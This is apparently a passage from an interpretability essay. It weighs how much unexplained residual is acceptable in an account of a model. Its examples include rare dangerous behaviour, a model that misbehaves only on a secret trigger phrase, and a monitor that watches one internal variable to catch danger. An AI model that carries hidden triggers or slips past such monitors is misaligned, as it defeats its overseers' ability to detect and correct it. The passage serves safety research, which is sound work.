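The acceptable residual may depend on what the account is for. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one request out of 100,000. An account that misses this but is right about everything else is 99.999% accurate. That may be good enough for an engineer trying to make the model faster, but not for a bank deciding whether to let the model make payments.

Random testing is a poor way to find such cases, because a tester would need about 300,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour at least once. If the model misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase, ordinary requests may never reveal it.

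Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that compressing a model into a short description loses the unusual cases where risks often arise. This is their strongest argument, but it applies to any high-level account, including those from representation engineering. It gives researchers a reason to examine what an account omits, whichever level they started from.

A proof of high average accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Under the 95.31% bound, the networks that find the largest number could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 inputs, and the proof doesn't identify which ones. Gross and colleagues' method also works with other distributions of inputs, so researchers could try to prove a bound for dangerous situations alone, but they would have to specify those situations first.

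An account with a very large residual can also be good enough. Suppose that an internal variable always takes a certain value before the model does something dangerous. A monitor could then watch only that variable, even if it explained only a small part of the network's activity. A few false alarms might be tolerable, but the variable must take that value every time the model is about to do the dangerous thing.

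The purpose-relative view gives sensible standards when we know which errors matter, but it is less helpful when the residual may contain a danger nobody has thought of. Haiku's refusal of the scrambled request, for example, depended on information in the error terms. Before we accept a residual in a safety case, we should look for inputs that make the account fail. A good account can help us decide where to look, as the averaging account did for the bracket model.
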